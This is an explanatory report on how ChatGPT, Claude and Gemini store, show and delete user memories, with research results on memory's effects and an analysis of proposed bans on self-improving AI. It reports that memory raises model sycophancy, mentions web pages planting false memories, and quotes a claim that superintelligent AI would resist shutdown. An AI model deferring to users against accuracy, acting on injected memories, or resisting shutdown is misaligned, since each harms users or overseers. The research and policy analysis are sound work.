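A ChatGPT user with the new system can open the summary and type a correction, or highlight a specific passage to correct. She can also see the sources listed below some answers. If an answer about dinner relies on a chat from March, for example, she can open that chat, delete it or mark it as not relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that OpenAI released the source list with a model called GPT-5.5 Instant.

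Neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete. The summary may omit some details, including those OpenAI considers "unsuitable for the summary", and OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. A user who finds nothing about her divorce in the summary therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has no memory of it. The older list was easier to check because each saved memory was a separate item.

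Claude's current design comes closer to full visibility. Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers is in a list of topics, and that the user can read, edit or delete each one. If a user corrects her company's name in one topic, the correction applies to every later conversation. She can also make the change by telling Claude in a conversation.

Users who have Gemini's memory summary can also add details, fix mistakes or remove lines, and they can open it by asking "What do you know about me?" The summary covers only past chats, but Gemini's answers may also draw on emails and photos. Gemini tries to identify the connected source it used, and users can ask if it doesn't.

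Gemini can also regenerate an answer without personalization, so the user can compare the two versions and see how much difference memory made. The comparison doesn't show which memory affected the answer.

### Deleting a memory

Suppose the vegetarian user has started eating meat and wants all three assistants to forget her old diet.

In ChatGPT, she has to delete both the saved memory and the March chat in which she mentioned being vegetarian, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats and can also draw on old chats. If she deletes only the memory, she removes a line from M in the update formula, M' = U(W, M, c), but leaves the conversation c in place. If the background process rereads that conversation, it may well write the same line again.

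OpenAI also tells users to check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Even then, a deletion takes time to reach every part of the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

She might instead choose "Don't mention this again", which only reduces how often ChatGPT refers to the information and doesn't delete the original chat, file or email. ChatGPT presumably has to keep some record of the subject to avoid it.

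In Claude, she can delete the note from the list of topics. But if she deletes only the March chat, the note remains. Under the older design, Claude dropped deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours. Anthropic does not explain the change. One possible reason is that a topic file can combine facts from several chats, which would make it harder to work out what to remove when one is deleted.

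The change also affects companies that automatically delete old chats. Anthropic says that memories remain when a conversation expires, but also that memory follows each company's retention policy. It does not explain how both can be true.

Deleting a chat does more in Gemini, where Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it. Google says users can also delete all activity from the last hour, the last day or any period they choose. Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default, but users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. Instructions a user has saved stay until the user removes them.

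Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes the documents and small apps a user made in it, which they may have wanted to keep, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. If a human reviewer has already looked at the chat to help improve the service, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

Even after a user deletes messages carefully, an assistant may be able to guess what she removed. If she deletes a chat from March but keeps one from June that includes a week of vegetarian dinners, a model can still work out how she used to eat. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) demonstrates the same problem with a conversation in which two later messages reveal a user's location even after the first two are removed. Gemini users can delete single prompts, while ChatGPT users have to delete an entire chat. But deleting single prompts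 helps only if the user notices which of the remaining messages reveal what she wanted to remove.

Dash and colleagues propose rewording messages before the assistant saves anything from them. They trained models to predict what ChatGPT would remember from a message and to suggest a more neutral wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that more than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. The tool is a research prototype, and it would do little for someone who needs advice specific to their circumstances.

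### Pausing, resetting and temporary chats

Users can pause or reset Claude's memory. During a pause, Claude keeps existing memories but does not use them or add new ones. When a user turns memory back on, Claude does not add memories from conversations held during the pause. A reset permanently deletes all memories, including those in projects.

ChatGPT's controls look similar but work differently. Turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user later turns memory back on. The same applies to "Delete and turn off memory", which removes the information in the memory summary but not the chats it came from. A user who wants to start fresh therefore has to delete their chat history as well.

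ChatGPT's older settings are more complicated, because saved memories and chat history have separate switches. If the user turns off chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI says that turning off saved memories deletes nothing, but doing so also turns off the use of chat history.

Neither switch stops every use of earlier context. OpenAI says it may use limited context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. It treats this use as separate from personalization.

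Gemini users can turn off memory, or they can turn off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their chats. Keep Activity is on by default for adults. When it is off, Google still holds new chats for up to 72 hours, and Gemini loses access to many connected apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps.

All three assistants have temporary chats, which leave no new memories. They differ in what they use and how long the company keeps them:

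- In ChatGPT, the user decides at the start whether the chat may draw on existing memories, and she can't change her mind later. If she saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and ChatGPT may learn from it.
- Claude's incognito chats don't appear in the user's history, and chat search does not look in them. But on business plans, owners can export them, and Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days.
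- Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and does not use them to train its models.

ChatGPT also has locked chats, which can use existing memories. Messages a user writes while a chat is locked do not personalize her other chats, but if she permanently unlocks it, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation.

### Administrators and parents

On business accounts, employers control some of the memory settings. An owner can turn off Claude's memory for the whole organization, which immediately and permanently deletes everyone's memories. Sensitive subjects have a separate setting, and even if the owner allows them, Claude saves nothing sensitive for an employee until that employee also agrees.

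Anthropic says that owners can't view or edit an employee's individual memories, but that administrators can export all memory. An employer may therefore still see what Claude has saved about an employee. The audit log does not record an employee's edits to her memories.

Administrators of ChatGPT workspaces can also manage memory. In its healthcare product and in workspaces for regulated businesses, OpenAI turns the new memory system off by default. Administrators can turn it on, but OpenAI's contract terms for handling American patient data do not cover it, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter such data when using it. Anthropic does not offer memory to organizations with contracts of this kind. For Gemini, the administrator of a work or school account controls how long Google keeps chats, and users may be unable to change or even see this setting.

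Parents have fewer options. OpenAI lets a parent manage some memory settings on a teenager's linked account. Google's saved info feature is not available to people under 18, according to its help page.

### Whether people know about the controls

All these controls depend on users knowing that the assistant remembers things. Zaman and Hoque, citing earlier research, say that most users assume what they disclose stays within one chat. *What should AI forget?* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that people often only partly understand what AI systems remember and how that affects the answers. It points out that current designs rely on users to notice what the system should not have kept and fix it one memory at a time.

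In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, the participants found it unclear how memories were created and wanted to decide directly what an assistant saves. One argued that users should edit the memories themselves, without the model refining them. Another wanted to set a time after which a memory disappears, and a third imagined something like a browser's incognito window. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have an incognito option now, but their help pages don't describe a timer for individual memories.

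Notices could help if they appear reliably. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" message did not appear every time it saved something. Making memories visible may also benefit the companies. *What should AI forget?* cites an experiment in which people rated a chatbot with memory lower when they couldn't see what it remembered, and higher when they could.

No one appears to have published a count of how often people open the memory page, correct an entry or delete one. The closest figure is from Dash and colleagues, who found that 40 of the 65 people with saved memories had never asked ChatGPT to save or forget anything. These were regular users, so the share who have never asked may be higher among the general public.

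The table compares the main kinds of memory by who starts a write, whether users can see the result, and how they can undo it.

| Kind of memory | Does the user request it? | Can she see it? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | Rarely: about 4–5% in the two studies | Yes, as a list | Yes, but she must also delete the chat it came from |
| ChatGPT, dreaming | No | Partly: the summary may omit details | Partly: ChatGPT may relearn it from remaining chats |
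| Claude, ordinary topics | Sometimes | Yes, according to Anthropic | Yes, by editing or deleting the topic; deleting the chat is not enough |
| Claude, sensitive topics | She turns on the setting once; Claude can then save unasked | Yes, with a notice for each save | Yes, one at a time or all at once |
| Claude, older summary | No, but she can ask for changes | Yes | Yes, by editing it or deleting the chat |
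| Gemini, saved instructions | Yes | Yes, as a list | Yes |
| Gemini, memory from past chats | Usually not | Partly: the summary shows the main points | Yes, by editing the summary or deleting the chat |
| Gemini, connected apps | She connects each app once | Partly: Gemini tries to name its source | Partly: changes to an email or photo can take days to have an effect |

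## How far memory changes what an assistant can do

Several of the proposed bans depend on whether an AI system "improves" itself, so it matters what memory improves. Researchers have measured three kinds of change. With memory, an assistant's answers can fit the user more closely, its behavior can shift (most often toward agreeing with the user), and an agent that keeps notes on its own work can complete more tasks.

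### Answers that fit the user better

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory in three ways. The factual recall test uses prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only by using something the user told it before, such as which camera they own. The preference test checks whether answers respect what a user likes or needs, as when a vegetarian asks for help with meal prep. The test of accuracy over time uses prompts whose right answer changes, such as a request for takeout from someone who has since come home from a trip.

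Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that three scores rose between the 2025 and 2026 systems: factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8%, preference adherence from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the same figures. If each score is the share of prompts that ChatGPT answered correctly, its error rate on the time-dependent prompts fell by almost half.

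OpenAI reported these scores itself, from internal tests. It describes the prompts only through examples, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

The scores also compare two systems that OpenAI's engineers built. In terms of the earlier formulas, the engineers changed the update process U, and they may have changed retrieval R and the model W as well. The higher scores therefore show that OpenAI improved ChatGPT, not that ChatGPT improved itself. To measure what the memory store contributes, OpenAI would have to test the same assistant with a full store and then with an empty one:

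gain = S(W, P, M) − S(W, P, ∅)

Here S is the share of prompts that the assistant answers well, and ∅ is an empty store. OpenAI's announcement compares its 2024, 2025 and 2026 memory systems with one another, but not with a version of ChatGPT that has no memory. On factual recall, the score with an empty store would presumably be close to zero, because the model would have no information about, for example, which camera someone owns. On preferences it would be higher, since some dinner suggestions would suit a vegetarian by chance.

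Even a large gain on these tests would not show greater general ability. In OpenAI's underwater photography example, ChatGPT could tell the user without memory that the camera, housing and flash have to be compatible. It lacked only the names of her equipment. If she had typed them into her question, she would probably have received much the same recommendation. The stored fact saves her from repeating herself but does not help ChatGPT advise someone with a different camera.

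How well an assistant uses such facts depends heavily on its model. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models the same lists of memories, averaging about ten items each, and asked 100 questions that required them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed some or all of the relevant memories in 2% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 23%, and the older GPT-4o in 53%.

Personalization can also make an answer worse. Pulipaka and colleagues asked another 200 questions for which some of the memories were irrelevant, such as memories of school when the question was about health. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for questions that provoke failures and counted a failure if even one of three attempts went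 wrong.

Other tests also found problems with personalization, however. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that mainstream models were 40% to 90% less accurate than humans at using stored preferences sensibly. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalization can introduce factual errors. In its simulation, language models playing users also learned facts less accurately from a personalized model than from an ordinary one.

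Stricter retrieval reduces these errors, but it also makes the assistant use fewer helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues filtered memories with the kind of similarity score described earlier. When they raised the minimum score from 0 to 0.6, distortion by irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant lost nearly all the benefit of having a memory.

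### More agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. It occurs without memory, but several experiments have found that stored information about a user can make it worse.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversation histories by having 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's history. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators about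 82% of the time.

The researchers tested the full history and also a memory profile, a description of the user that a model had distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
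| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full history, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, mattered more than the information about the user. If so, much of the change came from P, the instructions, rather than from M. Sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro even when the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student.

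Knowledge of the user mattered more for politics. The students rated how closely short explanations of political topics matched their own views. Explanations written using a student's history matched better only when the model could infer the student's views accurately, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what happens when a memory contains a mistaken belief about the question being asked. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and moral dilemmas, language models wrote a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a plausible misconception. The researchers then asked the question without context, with the whole conversation, and with only the memories that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had been right without context switched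 to the answer the misconception favored.

A stored opinion influenced GPT-5.2's moral judgments much more than its answers to factual questions. On the moral dilemmas, the model switched in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole conversation. With extracted memories, it switched in 41.2% of cases using a product called Mem0, 34.3% using MemOS and 18.1% using Zep. On the science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

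Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the sycophancy to what the products extract from conversations. In the original conversation, the user states a misconception and the assistant may correct it, but the memory often keeps only the user's statement. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, Mem0's sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers supplied the whole conversation but introduced it as a set of memories, the rate on the same dilemmas was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under minimal instructions.

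The influence also helps when the user is right. With Mem0 or MemOS, models that had memories of a user's correct belief corrected about 87% of the moral answers they had first got wrong, because the user already knew the answer.

Better memory design can remove much of the sycophancy. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracts with summaries of both sides of the conversation, the sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. This did not require worse recall, since accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%.

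Pulipaka and colleagues found far higher failure rates, with a median of about 97% across 18 models and a low of 59% for GPT-5.2. Their 200 sycophancy questions went through the same search for failures as the questions about irrelevant memories, so the rates show how strongly memory can influence a model under unfavorable conditions. Turning the memories off substantially reduced the failures.

None of these experiments tested the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as users get them. Jain and colleagues built their own profiles, Bensal and colleagues used other companies' memory products, and Pulipaka and colleagues placed invented memories directly in the instructions. The results also vary by situation. GPT-5.1 did not become more sycophantic with a general profile of the user, while the newer GPT-5.2 often deferred to a memory that contained an opinion on the question it had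 to answer. Stored text can change an assistant's behavior, but the size of the effect in the consumer products is unknown.

Mistaken memories can come from outside text as well as from the user. A web page the assistant reads, for example, can plant false memories that last into later conversations.

### Agents that keep notes on their work

The memories described so far are mostly about a person. An agent can also save notes about how to do its work, and these notes can raise its success rate on tasks unrelated to any particular user.

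In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out a series of tasks on websites such as online shops and forums. Each agent started with an empty store of notes. Before each task, the software searched the store for relevant notes and added them to the model's instructions. Afterward, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and wrote new notes about what had worked or gone wrong. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

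The notes became more sophisticated over time. One set, about finding a particular user's information on a website, began with advice to look for navigation links. Later versions added advice to check that the agent had the right identifier, use search filters to avoid missing anything, and compare the result with the task's requirements.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with a single model in three roles. The model attempts a task, draws lessons from the attempt, and turns them into short entries for a growing list of advice. The researchers tested this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email, and on FiNER, a set of tasks in labeling items in financial documents.

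The table shows scores from both studies. SWE-Bench Verified is a test of fixing faults in real software.

| Test | Model | Without notes | With notes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | +8.3 |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | +7.2 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | +4.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | +4.6 |
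| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | +3.4 |
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.5% | +17.1 |
| FiNER, correct answers supplied after each item | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 76.7% | +6.0 |
| FiNER, no correct answers supplied | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 67.3% | −3.4 |

The AppWorld agent had practiced on separate training tasks before the test. Without that practice, it reached 56.1% by taking notes during the test, still a gain of almost 14 points.

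On the website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash with notes scored 48.8%, slightly above the 46.7% that the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored without them. But on software repair, Flash with notes was still 15 points behind Pro without them. Notes can help an agent avoid repeating its mistakes, but they can't fully replace the skill that a harder task requires. Most of these models are well over a year old, and current ones may gain more or less from notes, although Zhang and colleagues also found gains with GPT-5.1.

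The losses on FiNER show how much the benefit of memory depends on feedback. In AppWorld, the agent could often see whether its program had run or failed. On FiNER, without the correct answers, the model had little evidence of which labels were wrong, so it could save its errors as advice in its notes. But the feedback need not be perfect. The judge in Ouyang and colleagues' system was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and the agents still improved.

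This process is a feedback loop, as in the earlier formula, Mₙ = U(W, Mₙ₋₁, cₙ). Good notes lead to better attempts, which produce better notes. But the same model W reads and writes the notes every time, which limits how much the agent can learn. The loop can also make the agent worse. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent using an earlier method, in which the model rewrites all its notes at every step. At one step it cut 18,282 tokens of notes to 122, and its accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

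### Notes about tasks and notes about people

One way to tell the two kinds of note apart is to imagine copying them into a stranger's assistant. "The user is vegetarian" would make the assistant's dinner suggestions worse, unless the stranger was also vegetarian. "Before counting a customer's orders, check whether the list continues on another page" would help anyone who asked for a similar task. Ouyang and colleagues similarly distinguish their work from most research on agent memory, which they say concentrates on personalization and handling long contexts.

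Users usually supply the facts about themselves, and the assistant only has to store them, whereas an agent works out lessons about tasks from its own attempts. Its memory can therefore end up containing knowledge that nobody gave it.

A consumer memory store could easily contain both facts about a user and lessons about how to do a task. OpenAI says ChatGPT remembers a user's projects and instructions as well as personal facts, and Claude shares its memory with the agent Cowork. Suppose Cowork prepares a monthly sales report and saves the note "Convert the dates before importing her sales file, or the import fails." The note is about one user's file, but its method would also work for other people with the same software. Anthropic's example, the conference budget, involves only facts. There appears to be no published count of how many notes in consumer stores are lessons.

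A useful lesson stays in one user's saved memory, so another user's assistant would have to learn it again. Consumer memory is therefore a slow way to build a more capable system, unless the company collects the lessons and gives them to everyone.

### Which changes count as self-improvement

The agents that learned from their own attempts improved themselves, in the ordinary sense of the word. They wrote the notes without needing human approval, and their scores rose on tests of general skill. An assistant that remembers a user's diet becomes more convenient for her but no more skilled. If it becomes more sycophantic, that may count as self-modification but hardly as self-improvement, since the assistant has become worse.

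The main objection is that this draws the line in the wrong place, and that personalization is a modest form of self-improvement. An assistant that can now choose the right equipment for the underwater photographer has become more capable for her, even if it can do no more for other people. She could have typed in the details herself, but a person could also type an agent's lessons into its instructions, and the agent would benefit just as much. The agent found its lessons itself, but that doesn't cleanly separate the two cases, because ChatGPT's background process also draws conclusions that the user never stated.

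AI researchers do not generally limit the term "self-improvement" to changes in a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues call their method "self-improving", and *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) counts changes to a model's prompts as agent self-improvement even though the weights stay the same. Someone using a narrower definition could object that none of the systems described above improved itself, because their weights never changed. The AppWorld agent, for example, would go back to scoring 42.4% if it lost its notes.

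## What proposed bans on self-modifying and self-improving AI say

Politicians and campaigners often call for a ban on AI that improves itself, but their published proposals tend to ban other things. Some would stop AI from building other AI, and others would ban any system above a certain level of ability, however it got there. One bill with "Self-Improving AI" in its title would not ban anything that AI companies do.

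### The parts of a ban clause

A hypothetical ban might read, "No AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval." It covers any AI system, but it forbids only changes to the system itself that improve it, so a change that makes the system worse is not banned. An improvement is legal if a human explicitly approves it. The sentence doesn't specify who would pay the fine if a system broke the rule.

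Each of these parts can be broad or narrow:

| Part of the clause | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Any AI system | Models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train |
| Forbidden act | Modify | Retrain |
| Part changed | Itself | Its weights |
| Effect required | None | A higher score on a named test |
| Approval condition | None, so no approval makes the act legal | Legal if a named official agrees in writing |
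| Who is liable | Anyone who runs the system | The company that trained it |

A breach occurs only if the system, the act, the part changed and the effect all match the clause, and nobody has given the approval it allows. Leaving out any of these conditions makes the ban broader. "No AI system may modify itself" requires no particular effect, so it could cover a spam filter that adjusts when people mark messages as junk. Adding "in a way that makes it better at writing software" would exclude the spam filter.

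Software can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a ban that begins "No AI system may" must also make a person or company responsible for violations. A company that designs a system to rewrite itself is easy to blame, but the drafter also has to decide whether a company is liable when its system does so unexpectedly.

Small differences in the verb matter too. A rule that no system may improve itself applies only once a system does so, while under a rule that no system may *be able to* improve itself, a regulator could act as soon as the ability exists. But it is much harder for a developer to show that a system lacks an ability than to show that it hasn't used one.

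### Bans on AI that improves itself or other AI

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross. One is that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between AI scientists from different countries, issued the statement in Beijing in March 2024.

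The scientists added that this includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The ban would therefore also cover a model that designs its own successor, which the word "itself" alone would leave out. An AI would break the rule even by building a system only as capable as itself, unless people approved and helped.

The approval condition is harder to interpret. IDAIS doesn't specify whether approval must come from users, engineers or government officials, or whether a company could approve an automated process once instead of approving each change. "Assistance" seems to require more than consent, since an engineer who clicks a button to accept a finished change has approved it but has hardly helped to make it. Read strictly, the condition would rule out fully automated AI research even if the company wanted it, though on a looser reading the click might be enough.

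The red line concerns what a system is able to do, so a developer would need a way to stop the system from improving itself until a person agrees. IDAIS wants developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Testing is the most realistic option for today's large models, but it can miss abilities that testers didn't think to look for.

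The statement covers every AI system, large or small, and does not specify whether "itself" refers to a system's weights, code or stored text. That vagueness is understandable in a declaration of principle. IDAIS left the rules to governments and suggested that they start by registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal, is even less specific. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, but does not name any, so it leaves open whether self-improvement would be one of them.

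The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* recommends a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, and especially on AIs "used to either improve themselves or train other AIs". A closed-loop system adjusts its behavior according to the results, as a thermostat does, while an open-loop system does the same thing whatever happens. The essay also warns that a system can look open-loop at one level and be closed-loop at another, such as a language model that never modifies its weights but uses memory and context to modify its behavior. Someone who based a ban on this essay could well intend it to cover some kinds of memory.

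ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, is more concerned with AI that builds other AI. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, sent to the White House in March 2025, proposes a federal regulator with the power to prohibit certain capabilities. Under the heading "No AIs Improving AIs", the proposal would forbid any AI to improve or develop other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". Because "particularly" doesn't limit the rule to those systems, it would also seem to cover an AI that helps with an ordinary program written by people, if that program counts as AI.

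This rule is about what AI systems do to "other AI systems", so it would not cover a system that changed only itself. But elsewhere in the same document, ControlAI lists "autonomous self-improvement" among the dangerous capabilities that the regulator should prohibit. The word "autonomous" suggests that self-improvement under human direction might be legal, while the rule about other AI systems has no such exception.

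ControlAI would require companies to get a license to train a model with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations, but the prohibited capabilities would be illegal in models below that threshold too. A separate license would cover changes that people make to approved models. The regulator would automatically approve new applications that closely resembled existing ones and did not significantly raise a model's capabilities.

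The rule against AIs improving AIs comes from *A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI published in 2024. According to the blogger starship006 (2024), who criticized it, the plan would deny AIs "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". An AI could still write "trivial functions" or correct a programmer's typos, but a language model could not train itself by optimizing its own parameters, or weights.

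In starship006's view, no one could draw a useful line between major and minor help. For example, a hyperparameter search program trains a model many times with different settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, and keeps the settings that work best. The code is short and routine, so starship006 would call it trivial, but its whole purpose is to produce a better model. Programmers also often edit functions that an AI has drafted. They could have written the functions alone, but more slowly, and it is unclear how much time an AI has to save before its help becomes major.

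The largest AI companies increasingly rely on this kind of help, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides. A strict version of the rule would make them change how they work, which some supporters would consider the rule's purpose.

When another reader made a similar complaint, one of the plan's authors replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand. The author said this left "most innocuous software untouched". A commenter then asked whether found systems would include nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, because training finds a model's weights by optimization. The commenter appears to be right. The definition excludes conventional software, such as a spreadsheet, but it does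 little to distinguish one modern AI product from another.

### New York's rules on changing source code

New York bill A3356 does not appear to ban self-modifying AI. It prohibits some AI systems and regulates modifications in detail, but the prohibitions and the modification rules are in different parts of the bill and concern different things.

New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025) went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology in January 2025. Part D would make it illegal to develop or operate an AI system that does any of five things:

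- uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behavior in harmful ways, or exploits a vulnerable group to the same end
- inflicts physical or emotional harm without a valid reason such as self-defense
- predicts what someone will do and reacts in a way that unjustifiably harms their liberty or interests
- obtains, keeps or spreads sensitive personal information in violation of privacy or hacking laws
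- operates weapons without meaningful human control.

None of the five things Part D bans involves a system modifying or improving itself. The bill focuses on what an AI does to people, so a self-improving system would be legal under Part D as long as it did none of the five.

Under Part D, an officer or employee who knowingly operates a prohibited system would commit a felony and face a civil penalty equal to the money earned from the system or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. New York's secretary of state could authorize a prohibited system only after a public hearing, and only if the state itself used the system or closely supervised it.

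Part B's rules on modification apply to companies with a license for a "high-risk" system, a category that includes systems that influence healthcare, drive vehicles or psychologically profile people to predict their behavior. A licensed company that wants to "modify" its source code (alter it in a way that changes how the system makes decisions) or "upgrade" it (add features or functions) must tell the secretary of state and wait for written consent before releasing the new version.

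The secretary has thirty business days to answer and can take up to thirty more. If the company hears nothing, the bill treats the change as approved, whereas IDAIS would require explicit approval. The review period for a complete rewrite of the code is 180 business days.

Updates need no approval. The bill defines an "update" to include minor improvements and corrections, but also "any other change intended to increase the functionality, compatibility, security or performance" of the system. A new feature increases a system's functionality, so it could count as both an upgrade, which needs consent, and an update, which doesn't. A company would prefer to call it an update.

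These rules mostly assume that people make the changes. A licensee must give notice if it "intends to modify" the code, so a company might argue that it had no such intention if the system rewrote its own code unprompted. But another rule requires all modifications to take place before the software reaches users, regardless of who makes them. The company would therefore probably be in breach if the system rewrote its own code while people were using it.

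The bill's definitions of these changes refer only to source code, the instructions that programmers write, and not to weights. A company could retrain its model from scratch and change every answer it gives, perhaps without altering a line of source code. To control how AI systems change, lawmakers would have to cover weights too, because weights determine most of what a modern model can do.

The bill mentions learning only in its definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which gives as one example software that can "learn from and adapt to new data or situations autonomously". The bill does not ban such systems, and requires a license only for those that are also high-risk.

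### Bans that set a limit on capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the best-known current American proposal. Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced it on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They did publish a two-part definition of what they want to ban.

Sanders and Casar, in their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

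The summary does not mention self-improvement, although Casar said the bill would stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. Banning systems that meet the published definition would discourage companies from using AI to develop them. But a system built entirely by people would be just as illegal as one that had improved itself to the same level. A system could also improve itself without meeting the definition, as long as it stayed well below human ability.

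The phrase "can easily be modified" might cover some self-modifying systems before they reach human level. It doesn't matter who does the modifying, so a system that could easily raise itself to that level would presumably already count. It is hard to decide what "easily" means, because a skilled team might need only a weekend for a change that would take everyone else a year.

The threshold is also unclear. The press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", but in the summary a system only has to match it. Matching people across "a broad range" of tasks is a much lower threshold than surpassing them at everything. The headline of Reason's hostile opinion piece says the bill would criminalize today's AI, and the summary's wording allows that reading.

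Sanders and Casar would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has set safety rules. They don't define that phrase in the summary, although the pause could affect far more companies than the permanent ban. Anyone who tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government forces a company to dissolve.

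A British bill bases its definition of artificial superintelligence on national security. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The *UK ASI Security Bill* defines such a system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

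This definition compares a system with the institutions that would have to stop it, not with an individual human mind. A program that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to the police or the army. The draft also refers to "precursor resources", meaning resources that can be measured by quantity, capacity or throughput. Computing power is an obvious candidate. ControlAI wants to monitor and restrict these resources, presumably because regulators can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a system could defeat an army.

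Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Alex Sobel, the Labour member of Parliament who introduced the bill, as saying that a superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". Sobel presented self-improvement in his speech as a reason to fear such systems, but the bill's definition depends on the threat they pose to the authorities.

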